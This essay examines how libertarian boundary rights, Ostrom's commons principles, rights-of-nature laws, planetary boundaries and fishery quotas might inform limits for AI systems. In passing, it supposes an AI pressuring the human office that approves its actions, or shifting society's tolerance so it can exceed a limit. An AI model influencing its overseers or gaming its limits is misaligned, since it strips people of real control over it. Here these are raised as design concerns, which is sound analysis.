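Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean property rights, taken seriously, would restrict polluters so much that they would also restrict much of the freedom Lockeans want to protect. This is the opposite of the free hand for industry that some people associate with those rights. Railton also thought Lockean theories might be too permissive about risk, because someone who exposes his neighbours to a danger that never materialises has not damaged anything they own.

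David Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant that comes from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster manufacturing, and whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. On the traditional view, people own their bodies, and the strength of this right doesn't depend on how much a particular breach hurts. That is why the state may not take a healthy person's spare kidney, however badly somebody else needs it. But it also means that justifying one itch takes as much public benefit as justifying taking the kidney, and ordinary economic activity causes millions of itches. Sobel later called this the "Problem of Trivial Infringements".

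The philosopher Matt Zwolinski presses the point hardest in the IEA's *Libertarianism and pollution*, concluding that a consistent libertarian can only hold his breath and wait to die, since exhaling would be an invasion. A commenter on the essay replied that pollution may be the use of a commons rather than aggression, because householders do not own the air around their houses. That might excuse letting smoke drift over a garden, but not letting it enter people's lungs.

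Another of Zwolinski's essays, also called *Libertarianism and Pollution*, uses an example from the economist David Friedman. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house is plainly aggression. If the owner has an absolute right to control his land, reducing the beam to the strength of a flashlight makes no difference, because the photons still arrive without permission. Zwolinski also objects to Rothbard's exemption for things people cannot sense. Because Rothbard held that value is subjective, he has no basis for telling an owner who wants his land free of radio waves, perhaps because he worries that they cause cancer, that his enjoyment is unaffected.

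### Elbow room for rights

Eric Mack, a philosopher who defends natural rights, thinks the problem comes from drawing the boundaries badly. People have rights so that they can exercise them. If starting a car or grilling on their own property violated the neighbours' rights, people could make little use of what they owned. A sensible account of rights therefore leaves some elbow room and does not count these minor intrusions as boundary crossings. A 2018 post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians builds the same idea into the definition of self-ownership, arguing that the most extensive rights everyone can hold at once must be compatible with "minor, unintended, and unavoidable intrusions".

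This is a good answer to the joke about exhaling, but it doesn't settle the soot case. Each person's share of the soot is minor and unintended, but the factory could avoid emitting it by closing, or perhaps by fitting a filter. "Unavoidable" has to mean something like "unavoidable without giving up too much", and somebody then has to decide how much is too much. If "minor" describes what each victim suffers, the total harm can also grow without limit as the number of victims rises.

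Zwolinski (2014), in a paper also titled *Libertarianism and Pollution*, finds that Nozick, Rothbard and Mack all fail to escape the problem entirely, though they converge on a principle of "live and let live". According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), he takes the phrase from Baron Bramwell's opinion in *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), an English case about smoke from a neighbour's brick-making. Bramwell's idea was reciprocity, in which householders put up with their neighbours' bonfires in return for having their own tolerated.

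Reciprocity works well between neighbors with gardens. Sobel mentions a related proposal that people might all accept small risks from others in exchange for permission to impose similar ones. Sobel also reports Railton's objection that the risks people impose on one another are very unequal. In the soot case, most of the million residents have no factories. The exchange is even more unequal with automated industry, because machines don't breathe the polluted air.

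Jan Lester, another libertarian, agrees with Zwolinski that the absolute prohibition fails, but for a different reason. His *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression* points out that a ban on smoke also imposes on people who need fires to cook and keep warm, so an absolute rule against aggression rules out both the smoke and the ban. Lester proposes defining aggression as proactively imposing costs on others, regardless of who owns what, and minimising it where the impositions clash, perhaps with one side paying damages to the other. In *A response to "Libertarianism and pollution"*, he insists that this is a theory of what liberty is, not a recommendation of consequentialist morality.

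Whatever he calls it, minimising impositions requires somebody to measure and compare them. It also gives up the feature that made Nozick's rights side constraints, since a policy of minimising aggression seems to require his bystander to kill the innocent person.

### Nozick's way out: cross the boundary and pay

Nozick himself recognised that a society that banned every act that might injure somebody "would ill fit a picture of a free society". Under his solution, which Sobel calls "cross and compensate", people may sometimes cross a boundary without asking if they pay the victim enough to leave her, in her own judgment, no worse off than if nothing had happened. Nozick would allow a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, that is, if those who benefit would be willing to cover the losses of those who suffer. He held that they should actually cover those losses. Noisier flights,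 for example, should continue only if passengers gain more than the airport's neighbours lose.

The scheme makes trivial boundary crossings cheap to compensate, and it doesn't sacrifice anyone for the benefit of others, since nobody ends up worse off. Nozick still wanted to limit it, for three reasons. First, if victims get only enough to leave them no worse off, the person who crosses keeps the whole gain, as though every dairy had to sell its milk at the lowest price it would accept. Second, people would live in fear if anyone could break their arm and pay for it, and it is unclear who would compensate those who were afraid but never injured. Third, the practice might use people as means. Sobel thinks these reasons are too weak to support the limits. The first, for instance, only shows that the payment should be higher. Without better reasons, Nozick cannot explain why compensation makes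 smog permissible but not a broken arm.

Risk is harder to compensate for than soot. Suppose a pollutant gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Each might accept a few cents for the risk beforehand, but on average one person will die, and if the polluter owes compensation for the actual damage, no sum can compensate that person. Nozick suggested that people might sell their claims to compensation for their own deaths in advance. He also held that society sometimes owes compensation to people it stops from taking risks. If the law forbids an epileptic to drive, for example, the people made safer by the ban may owe that person compensation.

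Sobel's main objection is that the scheme can still stop nearly everything. He imagines someone like the billionaire Howard Hughes, who is terrified of contaminants and does not care about the products of industry. No affordable payment would leave him as content as before, so one fussy person can close a factory that serves millions. The scheme also lets other people decide what happens to your body as long as they pay. Nozick objected to redistributive theories because they give people partial ownership of one another, and Sobel thinks Nozick's own proposal is open to the same objection.

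Joshua Rabinowitz's *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978) raised a different objection, that Nozick treats each risky act in isolation, as one person endangering another, although in ordinary life everyone both creates and bears risks. Rabinowitz preferred public rules that aim at an overall result, with democratic procedures for choosing who writes them. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian defends Nozick with a similar observation. If Joe dumps waste on Sam's land, Joe gets all the benefit and Sam bears all the burden. Smog from power plants is different, because the whole community uses the electricity and needs a common rule. Applying a cost-benefit test to smog need not treat anyone merely as a means.

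That is plausible where the people who breathe the smoke also use the power. If the soot factory's customers live in another country, its neighbours are closer to Sam's position. Once a public rule is meant to produce the best overall result, somebody has to judge consequences, which a boundary rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who holds the right, and on what terms

Rothbard would normally let a victim stop the pollution, while Nozick would sometimes make her accept payment. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave these two kinds of protection their usual names, property rules and liability rules. A property rule forbids others to take what you are entitled to except at a price you accept. A liability rule lets them take it if they pay a price that a court sets. Under a liability rule, Hughes could no longer close the factory, and a court would probably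 award him the same 50 cents as everyone else. He would be worse off in his own judgment, so the award would not meet Nozick's standard of compensation.

The right can also belong to the polluter. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal. A railway's smoke damages a farmer's orchard, but stopping the smoke damages the railway, so the question is which harm to avoid. In Rothbard's account of the argument, the smoke does $100,000 of damage and a device to prevent it costs $80,000. If the farmer holds the right, the railway buys the device to avoid paying damages. If the railway holds it, the farmer buys the device to save his trees. If the device costs $120,000, nobody buys it in either case. As long as bargaining is free, the legal right determines only who pays.

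Rothbard replied that it matters a great deal to the farmer and the railway who pays. He also pointed out that a farmer who loves his orchard might refuse anything under $1 million to let the railway blight it, yet be unable to raise $1 million to save it. The orchard then survives if he holds the right but not if the railway does. This is a sound objection to the claim that the outcome is always the same whoever holds the right, but it does not refute the point that the harm is reciprocal. If each party's use harms the other's, the physical facts alone do not show which is the aggressor, so Rothbard needs his homesteading principle to settle that.

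Bargaining with a million people also costs money. Suppose it costs $2 to find each person affected by the soot and make or collect a payment. A ban loses $2 million of value to prevent $500,000 of harm. Under a liability rule in the residents' favour, the factory owes $500,000 in damages plus $2 million in handling costs. That $2.5 million is more than the factory is worth, so it closes, although its benefits are four times the harm it does. It would stay open only if handling cost less than $1.50 a person. Under a property rule, the factory would pay at least as much, and any one resident could refuse.

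If the factory holds the right, it keeps running. That is the better result when the soot does 50 cents of harm per person, but not when it does $3, or $3 million in total. The residents would then gain by paying the factory $2 million to close, but collecting the money costs another $2 million, which brings the total above the harm from the soot. The table also shows what happens if handling costs fall to 10 cents a person.

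| Rule | 50¢ harm, $2 handling | 50¢ harm, 10¢ handling | $3 harm, $2 handling | $3 harm, 10¢ handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | closes | closes | closes | closes |
| Residents may refuse any price | closes | runs if all agree | closes | closes |
| Factory pays damages set by a court | closes | runs | closes | closes |
| Factory may refuse any price | runs | runs | runs | closes if enough residents pay and it agrees |
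| Residents may close it for a sum set by a court | runs | runs | runs | closes if enough residents pay |

With $2 handling costs, whoever starts with the right keeps it, regardless of the amount of harm. At 10 cents, damages set by a court give the better result in both cases. Automatic payments might bring the cost down that far, but someone would still have to work out whose lungs the soot reached and what it did to them. A general compensation fund or a pollution tax paid to the treasury would be cheaper, but neither guarantees that each person whose boundary the soot crossed is as well off as before.

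### Setting a threshold for trivial crossings

Most people want a rule that allows the flashlight and forbids the laser. Rothbard draws such a line by appealing to the senses, without weighing consequences, but the senses are a poor guide to danger. His test makes a whiff of a neighbour's barbecue an invasion, yet carbon monoxide, which can kill, has no smell.

Three philosophers who defend self-ownership, Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, have tried listing exceptions instead. They concede that strict self-ownership has radical implications. For example, if you put out a dangerous fire and accidentally send a chip of stone a hundred yards, where it flicks somebody's hand, you have violated his rights. To avoid this, they suggest exempting some combination of very unlikely boundary crossings, trivial harm, harm that nobody could reasonably foresee, and acts with enormous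 benefits to others.

The exception for enormous benefits requires weighing consequences. Foreseeability does little to help with pollution, since factory owners usually know about their smoke. Sobel argues that an exception for small risks would permit far too much. Under that exception, a government could hold a lottery to take people's organs if each person's chance of losing was low enough. Someone could play Russian roulette with a stranger's head if the gun had enough chambers. A carcinogen with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing each person who inhales it would be equally acceptable whether one person inhaled it or a billion did, and whether or not releasing it served any purpose. Exempting trivial harms causes similar trouble, and it would also leave pennies and pins unprotected. Nozick had refused to set a minimum for harms that are certain to occur for that reason.

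Sobel suggests replacing the threshold with a sliding scale. If a crossing does N units of harm, the act might have to produce at least 20N of good to be permissible. You could then borrow a tennis racket without permission to save a life, but you still couldn't take a kidney. Sobel does not claim that 20 is the right number. In the soot case, a multiplier of 20 would require $10 million of good to justify $500,000 of harm. The factory produces only $2 million, so it has to close. It may run only if the multiplier is 4 or less. The result also depends on adding up the harm to all the victims. If the benefits had to outweigh only 20 times one person's 50 cents, the factory could run even with a billion victims. The scale keeps some of the extra protection that rights are supposed to give, but whoever applies it has to estimate the good and the harm that each act does.

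Designers can set a threshold without weighing consequences, by choosing a round number or the limit of what people can smell, and a program can check whether it has been exceeded. But they can't show that the number is a good one without considering what happens above and below it. They also have to choose whether to limit each act or what each person receives from all sources. A limit on each act lets any number of small polluters add up to a lethal dose. A limit on what each person receives would prevent that, but, as Sobel notes, whether one polluter violates anyone's rights then depends on what the others have already done. A chimney that would be harmless in an empty valley may be a trespass in a crowded one. Someone also has to divide the permitted total among the polluters, much as tradable permits and fishing quotas do.

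## Give the shared thing a boundary of its own

A cap on the soot that reaches each resident protects the air only because residents breathe it. One could instead treat the shared thing as an entity with its own boundary. Poisoning a lake would then cross the lake's boundary even if nobody drank from it, and breaking up a village council would cross the council's boundary even if every villager kept their health and house.

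Critch already moves in this direction by including national borders and the lasting separation of two social groups in his list of boundaries. Davidad partly agrees. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggested to him that the boundaries are mainly those of humans, to some degree those of plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things", which Davidad accepted "to first order". His version might therefore cover a parliament, but he leaves the atmosphere to his separate list of conditions.

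### Which shared things have a boundary

Whether a lake qualifies depends on which of Critch's definitions one uses. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a living system has to carry out a decision process that maintains its own boundary. A village with a council arguably does this, but a lake doesn't make decisions. Critch's looser definition from March 2023, quoted by Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, requires only the "approximate causal separation" of regions in a physical or abstract space. A lake meets that definition, but so does a puddle. Davidad mentions that modellers might divide a flowing fluid into cells and track the net flow across each cell's boundary, yet nobody thinks that stirring the fluid wrongs the cells. Someone using the looser definition still has to decide which bounded things deserve protection.

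Agreeing on a boundary for the lake would not be enough to protect it under Critch's formula for infiltration. Streams normally carry water into the lake, so they belong to its passive boundary, the part through which outside influences arrive. Pesticide that comes down a stream enters through that passive boundary, so infiltration is zero, as it was for bad air entering the lungs. To protect the lake, somebody also has to specify how much pesticide the stream may carry.

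Institutions are better candidates than lakes for a boundary of their own because they act. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit describes his search for a theory of agents made up of other agents, such as a state and its citizens. He hasn't settled when a collection of agents becomes an agent itself. His working test, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing beliefs and goals to the collection helps predict what it does. This often helps with a corporation but rarely with a random crowd. The atmosphere surely fails the test, since physics predicts its behavior much better than attributing beliefs and goals to it would.

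Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that treats a group and its members as the same type of object, represents their goals, and describes conflicts between the two levels, including cases where the group gains agency at its members' expense. He knows of no theory that does all this. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalism comes close, but it represents actions better than beliefs or goals. Without such a theory, a checking program has no principled way to compare harm to a nation with harm to one of its citizens.

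People also have to choose some boundaries. In the comments on Lakin's exchange with davidad, a reader named Miyazono pointed out that most people would draw a human body's boundary in the same place, whereas property rights and a town's sovereignty depend on culture, local law and custom. Miyazono saw an advantage in allowing for chosen boundaries, because designers could build an AI to respect the ones the law already protects. But the AI would then inherit the law's gaps. A lake that no statute protects would have no boundary, and anyone with the power to amend the statute could move the boundary or abolish it.

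### The boundaries of a Swiss pasture

Villages have been choosing boundaries for shared resources for centuries. Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that the users of a pasture or fishery could not organise themselves to manage it, so the state had to take it over or divide it into private property. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described an imaginary pasture "open to all", where each herdsman keeps adding cattle until the grass is ruined. Cox (2024) points out in *Boundaries* that "open to all" means nothing limits access to the pasture. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied commons that had lasted, and the first feature she found in them was clear boundaries, meaning both clear rules about who may use the resource and a clear edge around the resource itself.

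One of her cases is the Swiss mountain village of Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its residents own most of their fields and gardens privately but share the summer pasture, forests and waste land. On 1 February 1483, the villagers signed articles founding an association to regulate this common land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to graze animals on the commons or cut timber there, and the existing members decided whether to admit anyone new. An inventory from 1507 shows that the villagers had set the boundaries of the common land by then. In 1517 they added a rule that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed during the winter.

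A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows to graze and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. Extra cows were also hard to hide, because the village counted each family's animals at the start of the summer to work out the family's share of the cheese. Ostrom reports that the land has remained productive for many centuries. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, frequent celibacy and emigration also helped by limiting the number of people living off the land.

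The three documents describe different things, though people call all of them boundaries. The articles of 1483 define membership, the inventory of 1507 records a spatial edge, and the rule of 1517 limits the number of cows. Only the spatial edge resembles a skin or a cell membrane. Members were allowed to cross it and did so every summer, so a member who sent fifty extra cows could have damaged the pasture without trespassing.

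### How well clear boundaries predict success

Clear boundaries are one of eight design principles Ostrom proposed. She also found that lasting commons have rules that fit local conditions and require users to contribute in proportion to what they receive. Most users can take part in changing the rules, and monitors watch both the resource and its users. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence, and there are cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments leave users free to organise. In larger systems, small organisations are nested inside bigger ones.

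Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. From the detailed studies they also extracted 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and other commons. They recorded whether each community had succeeded over the long term or clearly failed, and whether it met each principle. They left a blank where the information was missing or ambiguous, so the number of cases varies by principle. The table gives the most relevant results.

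| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear edge around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Restrictions on use that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
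| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Membership predicts success much better than the spatial edge does. The result for the edge is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Accountable monitors have the strongest association with success, so a well-drawn boundary may do little good if nobody monitors it.

These figures don't prove that clear boundaries cause success. They include only cases that researchers happened to publish, and communities that can agree on who belongs are probably good at agreeing on other things. Causation can also go the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of 95 Indian forest communities in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition.

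Clear boundaries were also the principle critics attacked most often, mainly on theoretical grounds. Several thought Ostrom's version too rigid for places where people need flexible access. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, have overlapping territories, manage some zones jointly and negotiate access to others as needed. Even so, several of these critics made clear they did not want a commons open to everyone.

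The larger doubt is whether the principles can work for large-scale pollution. Cox and colleagues analysed only resources that communities manage, and they accept that communities probably can't solve large environmental problems alone. They thought several principles, including nesting and sharing costs in proportion to benefits, might still apply at higher levels of government, but they had no data on this.

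### A river and a lagoon as legal persons

Törbel's association protected the pasture on behalf of the villagers. New Zealand and Spain have gone further and given rights to an ecosystem.

New Zealand did this for the Whanganui River in the Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, which settled a long-running claim by the Māori of the river. The Act recognises the river as an indivisible living whole from the mountains to the sea, with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Two people speak for the river in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown nominates the other.

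Spain's parliament passed a similar law in 2022 for the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on the south-eastern coast, after more than 600,000 people had signed a petition. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed blooms of algae, and many fish had died from lack of oxygen. A committee of officials and citizens represents the lagoon, along with a monitoring commission and a scientific committee. Anyone can go to court on the lagoon's behalf, even if the pollution hasn't affected them. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024.

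So far the clearest changes are in who may speak and sue. This matters for diffuse harm because a lagoon can sue as a single plaintiff, whereas a million residents who each lost 50 cents would not have sued. But the New Zealand Act left existing private property and water rights in place, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's headwaters. The Spanish law grants the lagoon rights to protection and restoration but sets no limit on nitrates, so someone still has to decide how much fertiliser violates those rights.

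The Spanish law also shows how hard it can be to choose a spatial boundary. It makes a legal person of the lagoon together with its basin, which is roughly ten times as large and contains much of the farmland that the fertiliser comes from. This makes ecological sense, but under a rule against intrusion, fertiliser that runs from a field in the basin into the lagoon never enters the protected entity from outside. It resembles the tumour in davidad's scheme, which grows within the patient's own boundary. If the boundary were drawn at the shoreline, the runoff would cross it, but the law would not cover the health of the surrounding land.

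### Planetary boundaries

The best-known limits on shared quantities are the planetary boundaries, which a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed in 2009. They identified nine processes that keep the Earth stable and able to support life, and proposed a safe limit for most of them. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) describes how researchers track each process with one or two control variables. One of the two for climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which has a limit of 350 parts per million and is now above 420.

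The 2025 assessment found that humanity had passed seven of the nine limits. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) lists them as climate change, biosphere integrity, land system change, freshwater use, biogeochemical flows (mainly nitrogen and phosphorus), novel entities such as synthetic chemicals, and ocean acidification, which was added that year. Only the ozone layer and atmospheric aerosols were still within their limits. The count was still seven in Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), a companion to the 2026 assessment that uses the Potsdam scientists' data.

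A boundary rule concerns crossings by an agent, but passing one of these limits need not be any single agent's act. Billions of people together raised carbon dioxide past 350 parts per million in the late 1980s. If an AI's only instruction were not to push the concentration past that limit, it would now be free to emit any amount, because the concentration is already above it. Its designers would have to forbid it to add to the excess or require it to help bring the concentration down.

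Critics have questioned whether the limits correspond to anything in nature. In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argued that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar case about biodiversity in 2018. William Schlesinger, a biogeochemist, had warned in 2009 that a threshold can also encourage complacency, because slow damage looks acceptable until the total nears the threshold.

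The framework's defenders can answer the first objection fairly well. They place each limit on the cautious side of what scientists know, and a limit can be useful without marking a sudden collapse, as a speed limit is. But where there is no natural threshold, the number reflects how much risk somebody was willing to accept, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

A planetary average can also miss local damage. The control variable for aerosols compares the haze over the northern and southern hemispheres, so soot from one factory would barely change it, even if that soot made the neighbours ill.

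### Silicon Boundaries

Researchers at Oxford and Theia Finance Labs are trying to find similar limits for the effects of AI and related technologies on society. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, March 2026) introduced the idea and described more than thirty possible boundaries in nine categories. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's programme page, also titled *Silicon Boundaries*, puts the number at 45. The categories include information integrity, social cohesion, political stability, health, and economic participation. The specific dangers include AI agents that pose as humans on a large scale and agents that multiply faster than institutions can monitor them.

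The programme gives two descriptions of a Silicon Boundary as though they were equivalent. One is the point at which technology begins to erode something a society needs to function, such as trust or working institutions. The other is the point at which the technology's costs outweigh its benefits. These are different points, since a technology might weaken trust slightly and still do far more good than harm. The first description resembles davidad's protected conditions, while the second requires somebody to add up costs and benefits across a whole society.

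None of the boundaries had a published threshold when the report came out. In a diagram comparing carbon with silicon, Thomä and Caldecott put 1.5°C on the carbon side and question marks on the silicon side. They acknowledge that the science is unsettled and that harm does not rise steadily with computing. The same computing power might do harm in one use and good in another, so they suggest it may be desirable to limit personal consumption while expanding uses such as healthcare.

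The thresholds may also move. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) summarises the report's argument that stronger regulation, digital literacy and robust institutions push a boundary outward, while weaker institutions bring it closer. This is probably true of societies, but it makes a poor instruction for an AI. A system about to exceed its limit could scale back its plan or try to change how much society tolerates, and designers would need to forbid objectionable ways of changing that tolerance. For now the programme is aimed mostly at investors and policymakers. A checking program could not use its framework without numbers, though the three-year work plan includes developing indicators and having experts score them.

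### Applying the three meanings to the atmosphere

In the atmosphere case, machinery on fairly bought land slowly makes the air unfit to breathe. Everyone breathes, so there are no outsiders for a membership rule to exclude, but a community could still adapt a rule from Törbel's articles. Buying land in the village gave the buyer no right to the common pasture, and a community could decide that buying land gives nobody a right to run machines on the common air. But the machines' owners and the people who buy the machines' products breathe too, so they are also members. Unless the community bans all machinery that uses the air, it has to decide how much each member's machines may use.

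A spatial boundary works no better. If it encloses the whole atmosphere, every chimney is already inside it, so smoke never crosses it. If it runs around each chimney's mouth instead, every emission crosses it. Exhaling would then count as a crossing too, which is the same problem Zwolinski's consistent libertarian faces.

A limit on a quantity can work if someone has chosen the right quantity. The nine planetary processes don't include the amount of oxygen in the air, since burning fuel has hardly reduced it so far. An AI could therefore stay within all nine limits and still suffocate people by using up oxygen. The limit also needs an authority to enforce it. Swiss summer pastures were rarely overused, according to Ostrom, but the exceptions included some that several villages shared without common rules. Countries that share the atmosphere are often in much the same position.

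The exception for consent raises another difficulty, because the air can't consent. Somebody has to do it on the air's behalf, as Te Pou Tupua does for the Whanganui. A guardian for the atmosphere would have to be acceptable to people with conflicting interests, such as those who depend on coal for heating and those whose islands are going under water. The guardian would also need a basis for its decisions. If that basis is a fixed limit, a program can apply it with little need for a guardian. If the guardian weighs each request on its merits, a human office is judging the consequences instead of the AI. That may well be an improvement, but a capable AI that needed the approval of one small office would have a strong incentive to influence its members.

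### When a group's boundary conflicts with a member's

Protecting a group can mean restricting the people in it. Ostrom retells a story from the Japanese village of Hirano, where a guard patrolling the closed common land came upon thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles to support their vegetables. They believed the headman had set the opening day too late and that they might lose the whole crop without the poles. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the local school instead of the usual sake.

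Everyone in that story had a reasonable claim, and the village could settle the matter gently because they knew one another. An AI that had to respect both the village and its households would need to know whose boundary takes priority. Davidad's example of surgery shows how easy this question is for a body, since the patient consents to the operation and the cells don't have to. Nozick insisted that citizens are not like cells in this respect. If a government could consent for everyone inside its borders, it could agree to let an AI flood a valley whose residents had refused.

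Requiring consent from both the group and every member would protect the valley, but it would also give each person a veto over any common project. Giving each person's boundary priority over the group's avoids treating people as parts of a larger body. This works well when the group threatens someone's life, but less well when a member is draining the lake through a pump on his own land. He can describe any limit on the pump as a crossing of his property boundary, which would then always override the lake's. A designer could avoid this by protecting members' bodies absolutely and letting the group restrict what they do with their property. Nozick would reject that compromise, since he counted both kinds of right as side constraints.

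The villages Ostrom studied relied more on letting members argue about boundaries than on ranking them. Törbel's citizens voted on the statutes, and a household that disliked the result could in principle move to another valley. Nobody can leave the atmosphere, so whoever sets a limit on its use must also decide what share each person, company or machine gets.

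## Divide a safe total into individual allowances

A boundary rule can protect a commons if every user has a boundary to stay inside. One way to set these boundaries is to work out how much use the resource can bear in total and divide that amount into allowances. Anyone who takes more than their allowance then crosses their boundary. An inspector can detect this by measuring what that person took, without studying the whole resource or what other users did.

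The legal scholar Daniel Cole argues that regulators who do this create property. In his chapter in *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), which he edited with Ostrom, he imagines a world with no pollution rules, where everyone may pollute the air and nobody has a right to clean air. In Cole's strict sense, a person has a right only if someone else has a matching duty. A law that limits emissions gives polluters a duty to stay under the limit and gives the public the matching right. If the law also guarantees each polluter a fixed quantity of emissions and forbids others to interfere with it, the polluter has a right too.

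These boundaries exist only in law. A boat's first tonne of fish is physically no different from its second, and davidad's test for a crossing, which compares causal models of a person, would not distinguish them. An AI's designers would have to write the allowances into the rule as legal facts. A follower of Nozick might also ask who had the authority to divide something that nobody owned. One possible answer is that allowances quantify John Locke's condition that anyone who takes from an unowned resource should leave "enough and as good" for others.

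### From a safe total to individual limits

Let S be the tonnes of fish in a bay, g(S) the amount by which they grow in a year, and hᵢ the catch of boat i. Next year's stock is

S′ = S + g(S) − (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

If the catches add up to no more than g(S), then S′ is at least as large as S. Now give each boat a limit qᵢ, and choose the limits so that together they come to no more than g(S). If every boat keeps its catch at or below its limit, then

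h₁ + … + hₙ ≤ q₁ + … + qₙ ≤ g(S),

and the stock does not fall. The same reasoning works for an aquifer, where g is the water that seeps back in each year. For a pollutant the signs change. S is the amount in the air, the hᵢ are emissions, and people have to keep the total at or below what natural processes remove.

Keeping to the limits is sufficient to prevent the damage, but not always necessary. A boat that takes 1.2 tonnes instead of 1 does no damage in a year when another boat stays in port, but its excess still counts as a crossing under the rule. The advantage is that nobody has to show that any particular boat made a difference, so the rule can cover small polluters whose acts would be allowed if each were judged separately.

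The derivation assumes that uses add up, that somebody knows the safe total, and that inspectors can measure every use. It also assumes that nobody can start using the resource without a share. This last condition is especially hard to meet with software agents because their owners can copy them. If every agent received its own allowance, an owner could get a hundred allowances by making a hundred copies. The issuer would have to give allowances to owners instead, or divide a fixed total into smaller allowances as the number of agents grows.

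### A fishery where every boat obeys

A common model of a fish stock is logistic growth,

g(S) = rS(1 − S/K),

where K is the largest stock the bay can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is small when few fish are left to breed and also when the bay is nearly full, and it peaks at half of capacity. Suppose r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 tonnes. At 500 tonnes the stock grows by 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year, so 100 boats can take 1 tonne each.

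If r is really 0.3, the stock grows by only 75 tonnes in the first year, and the bay loses 25 tonnes even if every boat always obeys its limit. The losses then get bigger, because a smaller stock produces fewer young. After ten years about 182 tonnes remain, and in the thirteenth year there are not enough fish to fill the quotas.

Managers can reduce the damage from such errors by making each allowance a percentage of a total that they reset every year. A manager who believes that r is 0.4 would let the boats take 20% of the current stock each year. If r is actually 0.3, the stock shrinks to about 333 tonnes and stays there, yielding 67 tonnes a year. That is less than the 75 tonnes that a better-informed manager could get, but the fishery survives. This method requires a survey of the stock every year. It also moves each boat's boundary, so a catch that was lawful last year may be a violation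 this year because the stock has fallen.

Another safeguard is a margin for error. *Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) describes how US managers estimate the most that boats could catch without overfishing, lower that figure for scientific uncertainty, and set the annual limit no higher than the result. They may then aim lower still in case boats break the rules. For healthy stocks in the Mid-Atlantic region, managers aim for 75% of the fishing rate that would give the largest sustainable catch. In the example, that would mean 75 tonnes, which is just low enough if r is 0.3, but a fixed catch of that size would still empty the bay if r were 0.2.

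The estimates generally seem to be too high for overfished stocks, where overestimates are most dangerous. Graham Edgar and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 when they compared assessments of 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. The Conversation's *Investigation reveals global fisheries are in far worse shape than we thought* (2024) concludes that management should be far more cautious. However, managers may not always need a stock estimate. The fisheries scientist Rainer Froese says in *Fisheries research overestimates global fish stocks, say experts* (2024) that they could follow four of five principles for sustainable fishing without knowing how many fish there are.

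### Catch shares and collapse

A catch share is a guaranteed portion of a fishery's total allowable catch. If regulators set only the total, every boat has a reason to race to catch fish before the others do. Catch shares slowed this race in a before-and-after study of 39 US fisheries, reported in Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). Fishing seasons became significantly longer, and boats spread their catches over more of the year.

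It is harder to establish whether individual quotas save fish. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, assembled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares (individual transferable quotas or a variant of them). They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003. The proportion was about half as high among fisheries with catch shares as among the rest.

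Because governments might have introduced catch shares mainly where fish were already doing well, Costello and colleagues matched fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species, and also compared fisheries with their own past. In the matched comparisons, each extra year of catch shares reduced the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, roughly enough to cancel the worldwide trend toward collapse. They calculated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003, but they warned against reading this as a blanket endorsement of catch shares.

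Their measure tracks the catch rather than the number of living fish, so a fishery can appear to have collapsed when its managers have cut the catch to let the stock recover. They used it because no worldwide database of fish stocks existed. Two years later, Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* that other studies had both reinforced and challenged the finding.

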